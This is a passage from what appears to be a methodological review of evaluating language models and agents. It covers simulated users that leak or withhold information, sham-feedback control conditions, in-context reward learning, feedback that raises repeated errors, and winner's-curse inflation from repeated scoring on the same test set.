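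The guessing line is therefore the score that perfect elimination would produce, and a real model may fall well below it. A tester can't measure learning by subtracting the line from a model's score, and has to look at what the model did after each message. The models in *Feedback Friction* are also old by now. Larger models gained more from the teacher in the experiments by Klissarov and colleagues, so the size of the shortfall probably doesn't apply to current models.

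### Simulated users

A simulated user is supposed to answer when asked, as a customer would, whereas a teacher's messages are supposed to help. The content and timing of the simulated user's messages can change how hard the task is.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much an agent's score depends on which model simulates the user. It tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family of benchmarks, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, and changed only the model playing the user. Across seven simulators, the agent's mean reward, in effect its success rate, ranged from .644 to .796. In retail alone it ranged from .588 to .886.

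Each task ran once per simulator, so some of this spread is due to chance. A rough calculation gives each overall mean a standard error of two to three percentage points. Chance could explain the order of the simulators in the middle of the list, but hardly the 15-point gap between the top and the bottom. A reader who compares two agents tested with different simulators could easily mistake a difference between the simulators for one between the agents.

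Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated users had followed their instructions. A language model wrote criteria for each task and graded the conversations against them. In 24.4 per cent of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken at least one instruction. Most often, it gave specific information that it had been told to withhold until the agent asked. One simulated user opened a telecoms call by giving the customer's name and telephone number, so the agent no longer had to ask for them.

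The pass rate gives some indication that a simulated user is sabotaging the agent, but almost none that it is doing part of the agent's work by disclosing information too early. Conversations with early disclosure had a pass rate 4.3 points lower on average than those without, and the median effect was slightly positive. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much. By contrast, a simulator that strayed from its goal, for example by ending the conversation too soon, lowered the pass rate by about 51 points.

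There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and one author checked only a sample by hand. Second, GPT-5.5 is a strong agent that would probably have asked for the customer's name anyway, so disclosure saved it effort without changing the outcome. An agent that tends not to ask would gain more.

Some agents don't ask users for information they need. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents run errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack, includes tasks that depend on something only the user knows, such as the new time for a family dinner. In 29.5 per cent of attempts at its standard tasks of this kind, the agent finished without consulting the user at all. A simulated user that volunteered the missing information would have hidden many of those failures.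 For the same reason, *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents can infer a user's preferences, limits what its simulated user can reveal.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, report even more breaches than Jain and Sandhu. They call an agent's success "illusory" if the simulator violated its instructions during the conversation. With the ordinary simulators they tested, 48.1 to 60.6 per cent of successes were illusory. Their own simulator, ARGUS, keeps an explicit list of the user's unfinished goals and updates it after each message from the agent, before replying. It reduced the share to 33.6 per cent.

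The word "illusory" is too strong, because a breach in a conversation does not mean that the agent succeeded because of it. The results from Jain and Sandhu suggest that the most common breach often makes no difference when the agent is strong. The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, since the studies used different agents, simulators and criteria.

*ARGUS* also shows that a more faithful simulator does not always make a test harder. When the model Qwen3-235B played the user in the retail tasks, replacing the standard simulator with ARGUS raised the agent's success rate from 50.4 to 64.4 per cent. In the airline tasks, it lowered the rate from 47.2 to 42.4 per cent. Ordinary simulators leak information and stray from the user's goal, and the net effect on the score depends on which fault is more common. Zheng and colleagues conclude that success rates are a poor measure of a simulator's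 quality, and these figures support that conclusion.

### A case where the text leaked more than the simulator

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, found that in one medical setting, a simulator that had seen the answer was mostly not a source of unfair help, though it is the obvious place to look for it. In these benchmarks, an agent reads a short description of a patient, orders tests, receives the results and names a diagnosis. The patients come from real hospital records, so a simulator has to invent results for tests that nobody performed. It usually has the full record, including the final diagnosis.

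Zhu and colleagues tested for a leak using 27,489 emergency admissions to an American hospital. They trained classifiers to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then measured how well the classifiers did on simulated results. When the simulator already had the patient's history, also telling it the diagnosis improved the classifiers' performance by at most 1.4 percentage points. Simulated results never indicated the diagnosis more strongly than real results did.

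The description of the patient mattered far more. Four language models picked the right diagnostic group out of 50 in 25.4 per cent of cases when they read a description built mainly from the record made on arrival. They were right in 39.7 per cent of cases with the kind of summary benchmarks use, which a language model writes from notes made after doctors knew the diagnosis, and in 45.3 per cent with the history from the discharge notes. The gaps appeared again in a second group of patients, at 11 and 18 points, under a rule that Zhu and colleagues had fixed beforehand.

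Zhu and colleagues removed summaries that name the diagnosis, as the benchmark they modelled does. They also deleted every diagnostic term from all the texts, but the gap stayed the same because other words, such as "melena" (black stools that suggest bleeding in the gut), still gave information about the diagnosis. These words act like the narrowing hint, except that they are in the question, so every model receives them before its first attempt. A first-attempt score can therefore include outside help even without a feedback loop.

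Hindsight explains only part of the gap. The hospital data have no notes of what patients told the emergency doctor on arrival, and some of the telling words may have come from that conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. They also found that six interactive agents scored 7 to 13 points higher on average with the later texts but kept nearly the same ranking. The leak would therefore distort estimates of how often an agent is right more than comparisons between agents.

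The audit also does not show that simulators in general are free of leaks. The study's main agent was right in 20.7 per cent of cases with real laboratory results and 19.6 per cent with none, so it hardly used the results, and a leak through them could not have helped it much. Zhu and colleagues then tested a stronger agent, which did use laboratory results, on 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually identify from them. It scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record and the diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. They call this comparison exploratory, and it does not separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the history. The study also covers only laboratory values, and a simulator that writes radiology reports in free text could hint at the diagnosis in many more ways.

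### What to check in the transcripts

A tester who has the transcripts can check for most of these problems. For multiple-choice tests, they can count how often the model repeats an answer it has been told is wrong, and compare its accuracy at each turn with the guessing line. A model that never repeats a wrong answer and follows the line closely is probably eliminating options. If the model's reasoning after each message uses the content of the feedback, that suggests learning, although a control with sham feedback gives stronger evidence.

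Searching written hints for the answer string is a sensible minimum. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one model to write hints for another that answers questions about images, and it adds a more sensitive check. One reader tries to pick the correct answer from the four options alone. A second reader also gets the hint, but neither sees the question or the image. If the second reader does better, the hint itself carries information about the answer. This check can miss a hint that narrows the choice only in combination with the question, so a person should still read a sample. In *Test-Time Hinting*, a manual check of 100 hints alongside their questions found none that gave the answer away.

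The method of removing leaked words also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnostic terms with a placeholder, a text classifier's score for naming the diagnosis rose from 49.1 to 52.5 per cent, because the placeholder was itself a clue. Deleting the words did not raise the score.

For simulated users, the tester can list the facts the agent needs and mark where each one first appears. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses such a list and counts a conversation as valid only if the user stated or confirmed every required item before the agent supplied it. This catches a user who withholds something essential, which would make the agent fail unfairly. To catch a user who discloses facts too early, the tester also has to note whether the agent asked for each item before the user mentioned it.

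What a simulated user says it did should match the log. In one conversation that Jain and Sandhu examined, the simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode on its phone but never made the tool call, so the phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent still passed. A language-model judge misses some such cases. Jain and Sandhu compared the logs with the required actions and found 54 telecoms conversations in which the user had skipped one, and 23 of these had met all the judge's criteria.

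Quality checks for simulated users also need testing. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as approving broken work, stopping too early or dropping the user's requirements, then ran sets of checks adapted from four earlier studies. The best sets detected six of the ten faults, one detected none, and some overall scores were higher for simulators instructed to accept broken work. None detected a simulator that excused the errors of one favoured agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks. Zhou and colleagues then built a set of checks that detects all ten faults, but they designed it knowing what the earlier sets had missed, and it may miss other faults. Since favouritism may look like ordinary politeness in a single transcript, a tester has to compare how the simulator reacts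 to work of similar quality from different agents.

Reading a sample of conversations by hand is still worthwhile, but the sample's size limits what it can establish. People who reviewed 100 *MultiVerse* conversations found that the simulator broke its rules in three. Yang and colleagues had simplified the simulator's job by giving it a short list of facts for each task and having it answer only direct questions about them, except when it corrected an agent that stated a wrong value. With three faulty conversations in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 8 per cent, so an evaluation that reports a two-point difference between agents would need a larger sample.

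Zheng and colleagues suggest scoring only the conversations in which the simulator followed every rule. This removes the unearned successes, but it can also change the mix of tasks, because simulators make more mistakes in long, complicated conversations. Repairing the simulator and rerunning the affected tasks for every agent keeps the mix the same. If that is too expensive, the tester can publish the score with and without the faulty conversations, along with the number dropped for each agent.

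## Control conditions that separate feedback from extra attempts

A transcript can't show what the model would have scored without a hint, even if it shows that the hint gave away the answer. To find out, a tester has to run the same tasks under several conditions, or arms, that differ in one respect at a time. The table lists five arms, from the least help to the most.

| Arm | What the model receives | What it adds to the arm above |
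|---|---|---|
| First attempt | The task, once, in a fresh context | – |
| Equal-budget resampling | The task several times, each in a fresh context | More chances to succeed |
| Revision without feedback | Its own earlier attempts and a request to improve them | Sight of its own work |
| Sham feedback | Its earlier attempts and a message with the form and length of real feedback but no valid information | The message's length, template and instruction to retry |
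| Real feedback | Its earlier attempts and the real message | The message's content |

Each arm's score minus the score of the arm above it estimates the effect of what that arm adds. Suppose a model solves 40 per cent of tasks on its first attempt, 52 per cent with resampling, 55 per cent with sham feedback and 61 per cent with real feedback. A tester who ran only the first and last arms would report that feedback added 21 points. With the other two arms, the tester can attribute 12 points to retries, 3 to the interactive format and 6 to the content of the feedback. The example has no arm for revision without feedback, so the 3 points combine the effect of seeing earlier work with the effect of getting any message at all.

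The parts always add up to the total, but their sizes depend on the order in which the arms are compared. Retries add 12 points over a single attempt, but they might add much less for a model that already has good feedback.

### Rules that every arm has to share

The subtraction only works if every arm uses the same rules for ending a task and choosing the answer that counts. In the invented example, suppose the tester counts a task as solved if any revision passes, but grades only the last of the independent samples. Independent attempts are equally good on average, so the resampling arm would score 40 per cent instead of 52. The 12-point gain from retries would disappear, and the interactive format would seem to add 15 points. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) warns that pass@k depends on the number of candidates, the selection rule and the validation budget. If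 a study compares a single-shot model with an agent that makes dozens of test-driven attempts, the paper recommends presenting the result as a comparison of whole systems.

When a test stops at the first correct answer, each further turn also reveals to the model that its previous answer was wrong. This happens in the sham arm too, so the difference between the real and sham arms measures only what the feedback message adds to that verdict. To remove the verdict from the sham arm, a tester has to run every arm for a fixed number of turns and grade the answers afterwards.

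Resampling also needs some randomness. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at temperature zero a model gives almost the same answer every time. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared up to five rounds of repair at temperature zero with five independent samples at temperature 0.8 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Repair matched or beat resampling for the three stronger of four models. For one 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage was 2.4 percentage points, or about four problems. The result may well be right, but the two conditions differed in temperature as well as in feedback.

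The word "budget" also needs a definition, because a model that revises has to read its earlier attempts, so the same number of attempts can use different amounts of text. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repair used 11 to 54 per cent fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than resampling. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that repair used more tokens than resampling in smaller models, partly because resampling succeeded more often and so could stop earlier.

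### What to put in a sham message

Real feedback about a different failure is a convenient sham control. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that write code for tasks such as grasping an object. Feedback from other failures helped the agents recover about as often as feedback chosen to match the type of failure. Fixed guidance did about as well. Agents that had fixed guidance from the first attempt onward reached a similar overall success rate with fewer tokens per solved task.

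The feedback in that experiment seems to have worked mainly as general instructions, much like the feedback prompt that Huang and colleagues found to be more complete than the opening prompt. If feedback includes advice that applies to any attempt, the tester should add an arm that gives that advice at the start. The paper's comparison did not fully isolate the effect of early guidance, because the arm that received it also had a different instruction for writing the code.

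A mismatched message can also mislead the model, for example by advising it to grip an object at its centre when the task requires gripping the rim. The sham arm then scores too low, and the content of the real feedback looks more valuable than it is.

An interactive format can also lower a model's score by showing the model its own failed work. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* gave code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight attempts. The two smaller models scored 6.1 and 6.9 points lower with sham feedback than with resampling. Real feedback added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points over sham feedback for the three sizes, respectively, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

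*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also tested small code models with sham feedback and a matched budget, but it attributes a benefit to the facts obtained by running the program. It used only problems where every attempt in an initial pool had failed. This may explain the disagreement, since feedback can help more on problems that resampling doesn't solve.

### Do models learn from rewards in the prompt?

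Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Some researchers argue that language models can do something similar without changing their weights, by reading their earlier attempts and the rewards those attempts earned. They call this in-context reinforcement learning, and resolving the dispute over it depends on choosing the right control condition.

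In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers by arithmetic. GPT-4.1 saw all its earlier attempts, with a reward after each step, and tried again for 50 rounds. It solved 90 per cent of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent with independent samples. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own ratings of whether it could still reach 24, so they contained no outside information about the answer.

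The same experiment also shows that the first-attempt score can be a poor predictor of the result of resampling. GPT-4.1 solved 6 per cent of the problems in a single pass and 49 per cent in 50 independent attempts. If the problems had all been equally hard, it would have solved about 95 per cent in 50 attempts.

The rewards account for only part of the 41-point advantage over resampling. The model also saw its earlier attempts and received instructions to explore new answers or build on the best ones. Song and colleagues therefore tested one version with every reward set to zero and another with an instruction to explore but no rewards, and both did worse. They also reported gains in creative writing, simulated science experiments (the ScienceWorld benchmark) and competition mathematics, with several other models. On the AIME mathematics problems, however, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode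 solved 80 per cent with rewards and 83 per cent when it criticised its own work.

A reward of zero for every attempt is a poor sham, because the model sees even its good attempts scored as failures. Random rewards stay in the usual range but don't depend on the quality of the attempt. Kwon and colleagues tested random rewards, flipped rewards that gave the worst attempts the best marks, and no rewards at all. They ran Qwen-3.5-9B on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

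The model improved well beyond independent sampling in every version, and the curves hardly differed, though flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming problems. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing earlier attempts. On MBPP+, showing the model attempts with scrambled lines worked about as well as showing intact ones, while showing it attempts at other tasks worked much worse.

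In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues fixed the five attempts in the prompt and changed only the rewards. They tested six small or mid-range models, from Qwen-3-4B to GPT-5-mini, on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, true rewards did not improve on independent sampling. In 133, true rewards helped, but random or flipped rewards helped at least as much. Only 14 pairs, or 3.9 per cent, were sensitive to the rewards, meaning that true rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and independent sampling.

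That last figure probably understates the effect of rewards. A tie counts as insensitive, so a problem that the model solves perfectly under every condition can't show sensitivity. When attempts accumulated from round to round, reward-sensitive tasks accounted for half of the improvement on MBPP+. The averages are also imprecise. On HumanEval+, for example, true rewards beat no rewards by 3.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.0. In ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards did lower the score when they were words such as "failure" and "success" instead of numbers. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models.

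The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the Game of 24, the model received four rewards per attempt and could see which step went wrong, whereas a single pass rate for a whole program gives much less information. Song and colleagues also had a model reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training, rewarding it for how much of the real text it recovered. Independent sampling soon levelled off, but the version with rewards kept improving over 200 rounds. Some models can therefore use rewards on some tasks. A rising curve is not enough to establish this, however, because Kwon and colleagues found that the curve can rise just as fast when the rewards are meaningless.

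### A closely matched sham, and a judge that needed checking

*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studied two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, that write tests for programming problems. Each test has an input and an expected output, and the score is the share of known faulty programs that the tests catch.

Measuring the effect of feedback first required dealing with an unreliable judge. A common shortcut is to run each test input on one program that a competition site has accepted and treat its output as correct. But if a problem allows only positive numbers and a test enters zero, the accepted program will still print something. If other programs print something else, the test will wrongly appear to have caught faults in them.

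Liang and colleagues compared a single call to the model with a method they call evolution, in which software makes six small changes to the first inputs and keeps the tests that catch the largest number of faulty programs. Evolution appeared to add 10.6 to 13.4 points. They then ran the chosen tests on the other accepted programs and dropped any test on which the programs disagreed. The gain fell to between −1.5 and 2.2 points, so 9.5 to 14.9 points of the apparent gain had come from the judge. One additional accepted program was enough to expose most of this false gain. After the correction, generating the same number of candidates through independent calls beat evolution by 6.0 to 18.8 points.

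Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the dropped inputs without knowing which method had produced them. When the results are weighted to represent all the dropped inputs, both students judged 94 per cent invalid and about 4 per cent valid. The correction was therefore slightly too strict, but it dropped far too few valid inputs to explain the lost gain. Extra searching finds errors in the judge as well as better answers, and none of the five arms protects against that.

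Evolution doesn't send any results back to the model, so this inflated gain doesn't measure the effect of feedback. Liang and colleagues tested feedback in a separate loop of three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, the model saw its earlier inputs, which faulty programs each one had caught, and which programs remained uncaught. The sham version kept the template, number of rounds, amount of history and number of caught programs the same, but shuffled which input had caught which program.

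On 114 problems, real feedback lowered Qwen2.5's score by 6.1 points relative to resampling and raised Qwen3.5's by 2.7. Sham feedback had nearly the same effects, −6.2 and +3.2 points, leaving differences of only 0.1 and −0.5 between real and sham. Without the sham arm, the real feedback would have appeared to harm one model and help the other. Formatting problems probably caused much of Qwen2.5's drop, because the software could read only about a quarter of its replies in the later rounds.

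The sham feedback still indicated roughly how well the model was doing. The subtraction therefore isolates the value of knowing which test caught which program, and any value of the general progress information is counted as part of the effect of the interactive format.

Liang and colleagues had designed this sham after running the real feedback on the same problems, so they planned a cleaner follow-up with 200 unused problems. Their rule required 20 faulty programs per problem and at least 40 suitable problems from each of two sources. One source had only 36, so they stopped the study before running any model. They then lowered the requirement to 18 faulty programs per problem, which left 138 problems. They made this change after seeing how many problems qualified but before seeing any model's results, and they don't present the follow-up as a clean confirmation.

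In the follow-up, real feedback beat sham feedback by 1.99 points for Qwen2.5 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 3.88) and by 0.28 points for Qwen3.5 (−1.41 to 2.03). On the problems that met the original requirement of 20, the differences were 1.59 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.33 for Qwen3.5, so the amendment alone doesn't explain the positive estimates. But the Qwen2.5 difference fell to −0.30 points when Liang and colleagues kept equal numbers of usable tests from both arms. Real feedback may help a model produce usable tests, so this adjustment could have removed part of a true effect.

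### Why an interval that crosses zero does not show equivalence

The interval for Qwen3.5 includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect, but also with a loss of 1 point or a gain of 2. A very small experiment will almost always produce an interval that includes zero, whether or not the feedback works.

To show that two arms are equivalent, a tester has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then obtain an interval that lies entirely within that margin. Liang and colleagues set the margin at 2 points in either direction. The interval for Qwen3.5 extended to 2.03, just outside the margin. The interval for Qwen2.5 excluded zero but extended well past 2, so it didn't show equivalence. It didn't show an important advantage either, because that required the whole interval to lie above 2. Liang and colleagues classed both results as inconclusive.

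*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) tested a language model that helped choose laboratory measurements and edit the model that learned from them. It detected no advantage for repeated use of feedback over random edits or a single recommendation at the start. The paper concludes that the results don't establish that repeated feedback was better than these alternatives or equivalent to them.

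Suppose that, in the invented example, the model solves 13 of 100 tasks only with real feedback and 7 only with sham feedback, and gets the same result in both arms on the other 80. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3 to 15. With the same proportions, the tester would need about 210 tasks to exclude zero from the interval, and about 1,900 to narrow it to 2 points on either side of the estimate.

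### Written feedback that does help

Feedback content clearly matters when it identifies an error that the model would otherwise miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took answers to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, for example by reversing a condition in code. This produced 2,000 answers with known errors. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment on how to fix it.

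Gemini 3 Flash corrected the planted error in 86.3 per cent of cases without feedback and 95.6 per cent with it. Qwen3-8B gained 32 to 35 percentage points with feedback (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). The comparison has no sham-feedback condition, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried weaker comments on a subset of the answers.

| Comment from the simulated user | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
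|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says that there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is a partial control, because its comment is a request for a correction that doesn't identify the error. By that comparison, the details in the full comment added about 6 points for Gemini and 21 for Qwen. These gains come from oracle feedback, since the model that planted each error also wrote the comments.

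Comments from real users also helped. On 1,000 examples from actual conversations, they raised the rate of resolved complaints from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen. This evidence is weaker because the model that judged whether a revision had resolved the complaint often disagreed with human reviewers. Its agreement with them was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

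The choice of judge can hide such gains completely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the revision made with feedback in 54.6 per cent of cases with planted errors and only 34 per cent of cases from real conversations. It tended to reward changes in style. A tester who compares arms by general preference could therefore conclude that useful feedback did nothing, so scoring should depend on whether the specific error is gone.

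### When more turns lower the score

Showing a model its failures can make it repeat them. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office where they call tools such as a calendar. When a call fails, a typical harness adds the call and the error message to the model's context. Adding them raised the probability that the model would choose the failed call again, out of four possible calls, from 6 to 54 per cent.

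Gumaan then kept the failed call in the context but replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the call alone accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect. Kwon and colleagues saw a similar tendency in the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. When its prompt contained ten earlier programs, 34 per cent of its outputs reproduced one of them, compared with 16 per cent when the prompt left them out. Labelling all ten programs as failures lowered the figure only to about 27 per cent.

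Less repetition doesn't necessarily mean more solved tasks. When Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, 31 per cent of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier failures, and it solved 42 per cent of the tasks. Blocking repeated calls cut the share of repeats to 8 per cent without changing the success rate. Deleting failed calls from the context raised the share to 80 per cent, because the model ran without randomness, so an identical context led to an identical call. A resampling arm at temperature zero would fail for the same reason.

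Longer conversations can also lower scores when nobody corrects the model. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) rewrote single programming requests as three-turn conversations with the same final goal. The turns added features, changed the requirements or reorganised the code. Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9 per cent of the single requests, but only 30.8 per cent when the features arrived one turn at a time.

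Rawal and colleagues tested whether the length of the conversation caused the drop in scores by replacing the first two turns with unrelated programming tasks. On the part of the benchmark where they ran this control, o4-mini scored 56.8 per cent on single requests, 58 per cent after the unrelated turns, and 38.7 per cent when the turns added features to the same program. Length therefore explains none of the drop for that model, although Qwen3 8B lost about 6 points after unrelated turns. In the tasks that added features, the testing software joined the code from all three turns before running the tests, which may have caused some of the drop. These models date from 2025, so the size of the drop may also differ for current ones.

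*TurnWise* provides a matched single-turn baseline for ordinary chat. Each conversation has up to eight user turns on related topics, and the final request makes sense on its own, so the model can answer it with or without the conversation. Every tested model received the same history because a fixed model wrote the earlier replies.

Nine of the ten models in the main comparison did worse at the end of a conversation than in a single turn. GPT-5 Chat's conversational answer beat its single-turn answer 40.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2's did so 47.6 per cent of the time. Only Qwen 3 8B did better in conversation, at 53.2 per cent. For most of these models, a tester who compared a corrected answer late in a conversation with a single-turn score would underestimate how much the correction helped, because the single-turn baseline is too high.

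## Repeated scoring on the same test set

Keeping whichever harness scores best on a set of tasks can raise the score without improving the system, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

### The best of 20 equal harnesses

Suppose a tester tries 20 harnesses, each with a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and gives each one 100 questions. A score from 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring harness should therefore score about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69 per cent, although it is no better than the other 19. On 100 new questions, it would average 60 per cent.

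This is called the winner's curse. A candidate picked for its high score has usually been lucky as well as good. With 100 equally good harnesses, the highest score would be about 72 per cent. With 20 harnesses and 1,000 questions each, it would be about 63 per cent.

The calculation assumes that luck affects each harness's score independently, as it would if the tester drew separate questions for each one. Most testers use the same questions for every harness, so some of the luck is common to all 20. An easy batch of questions raises every score without giving any harness an advantage. If half of the variance is common, the expected best score falls to about 66.5 per cent. If all the harnesses solve exactly the same questions, their scores are identical and picking the best adds nothing. But if every harness has a 60 per cent chance on every question, independently of the others, sharing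 the questions changes nothing and the expected best score is still 69 per cent.

### Loops that keep every apparent improvement

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in small Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model read its current instruction and four examples of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The software scored these on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were classifying questions by type (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). To measure how good each final instruction really was, Hu and Tang tested it on a further 600 questions that the loop had not used.

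With 16 questions in the fixed set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the loops with 16 questions appeared to gain 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Most rewrites were harmful, and after the first round only 4 to 39 per cent of them improved held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task. The loop therefore had many chances to keep a bad version that had scored well by luck.

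Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts, when they ran it with a newer model and used scores on 16 validation questions to guide the search.

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

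The GEPA paper reports its results on separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine its published gains. But they show what a user would conclude from the validation scores alone.

A larger validation set makes the reported gain more accurate, but it doesn't always lead to a better instruction. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two models. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference. GEPA's real gains didn't grow either, partly because scoring each program on only 16 questions let it try about ten times as many.

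### Corrections for the winner's curse

The simplest correction is to score the first and last versions on questions that the loop never used. Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to score its candidates. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

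Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. One rule picked the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the simple loop on held-out accuracy. A threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant overall. Requiring each change to pass a conventional significance test lowered accuracy on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models, because the test avoided false improvements mostly by rejecting real ones.

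*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for use after a search has ended. The tester freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a separate pool of questions. The software splits the pool in half, uses the scores on one half to weight the candidates, and measures the weighted mix on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results. In tests with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's score, which is what testers usually report, was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

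The comparison favours SIREN because the reference value is the performance of the weighted mix, which is what SIREN estimates. The weights in the main experiments are nearly equal, so this estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. A candidate that scores 69 per cent gets only 9 per cent more weight than one that scores 60 per cent. A tester who intends to deploy the top candidate needs to know that candidate's own performance instead. Some of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may be a real advantage of that candidate, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their figure combines any such advantage with the inflation from repeated scoring.

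The winner's curse can also make a later improvement look too small. Suppose a developer picks the best of several models on 256 questions, trains an updated version, and compares the two using the old model's existing scores. Luck in the selection inflates the old model's score, so the update's gain looks smaller than it is. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the selected models scored 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on the selection questions. Their updates' scores were less inflated, so the comparison understated the gain by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average.

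Chen and Li use this to justify reusing the old scores in an exact test. The tester counts the questions that only the update gets right and those that only the old model gets right. Suppose the counts are 12 and 3. A fair coin tossed 15 times gives 12 or more heads 1.8 per cent of the time, which is below 5 per cent, so the tester accepts the update. Reusing the old scores halves the number of new answers needed, since 256 new answers give 256 comparisons instead of 128. Chen and Li prove that picking the winner first doesn't raise the rate of false acceptances above 5 per cent, even if the candidate models tend to fail on the same questions.

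The proof requires independently drawn questions, right-or-wrong scoring, and a developer who decides how to make every possible update before seeing the selection scores. An agent that reads its failures and designs the next change around them breaks the last condition. The guarantee also covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over a long series. In the planned experiments, the test led to about the same accuracy as one with entirely fresh questions, differing by 0.2 points in either direction.

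### Adaptive reuse and the description-length bound

The tester in the 20-harness example could have written every harness before seeing any scores. An agent that edits its harness after each score uses earlier results to choose later candidates, which is adaptive reuse of the test set. Counting only the candidates the agent submitted understates the risk, because different scores would have led it to different candidates.

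In the worst case, adaptive reuse makes a score meaningless. A program with no knowledge of the subject could score 100 per cent on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions by starting with random answers, changing one at a time, and keeping each change that raises the total. This would take at most 101 submissions, and the program would still get only about half of any new questions right.

A bound on the damage comes from counting everything the agent could have ended up with. For one system that the tester fixes in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives the chance that its score on n independent questions differs from its true accuracy by more than ε. That chance is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If the search could have ended with any of M systems, the chance that at least one of them has such an error is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to an allowed error probability d and solving for ε gives

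|test score − true accuracy| ≤ √(log(2M/d) / (2n))

with probability at least 1 − d. The logarithm is the natural one. M counts the descriptions through which the test data can influence the result, such as all the possible sequences of verdicts that an agent might receive. The tester has to fix the set of possible descriptions, and the way each one leads to a system, before looking at the test data.

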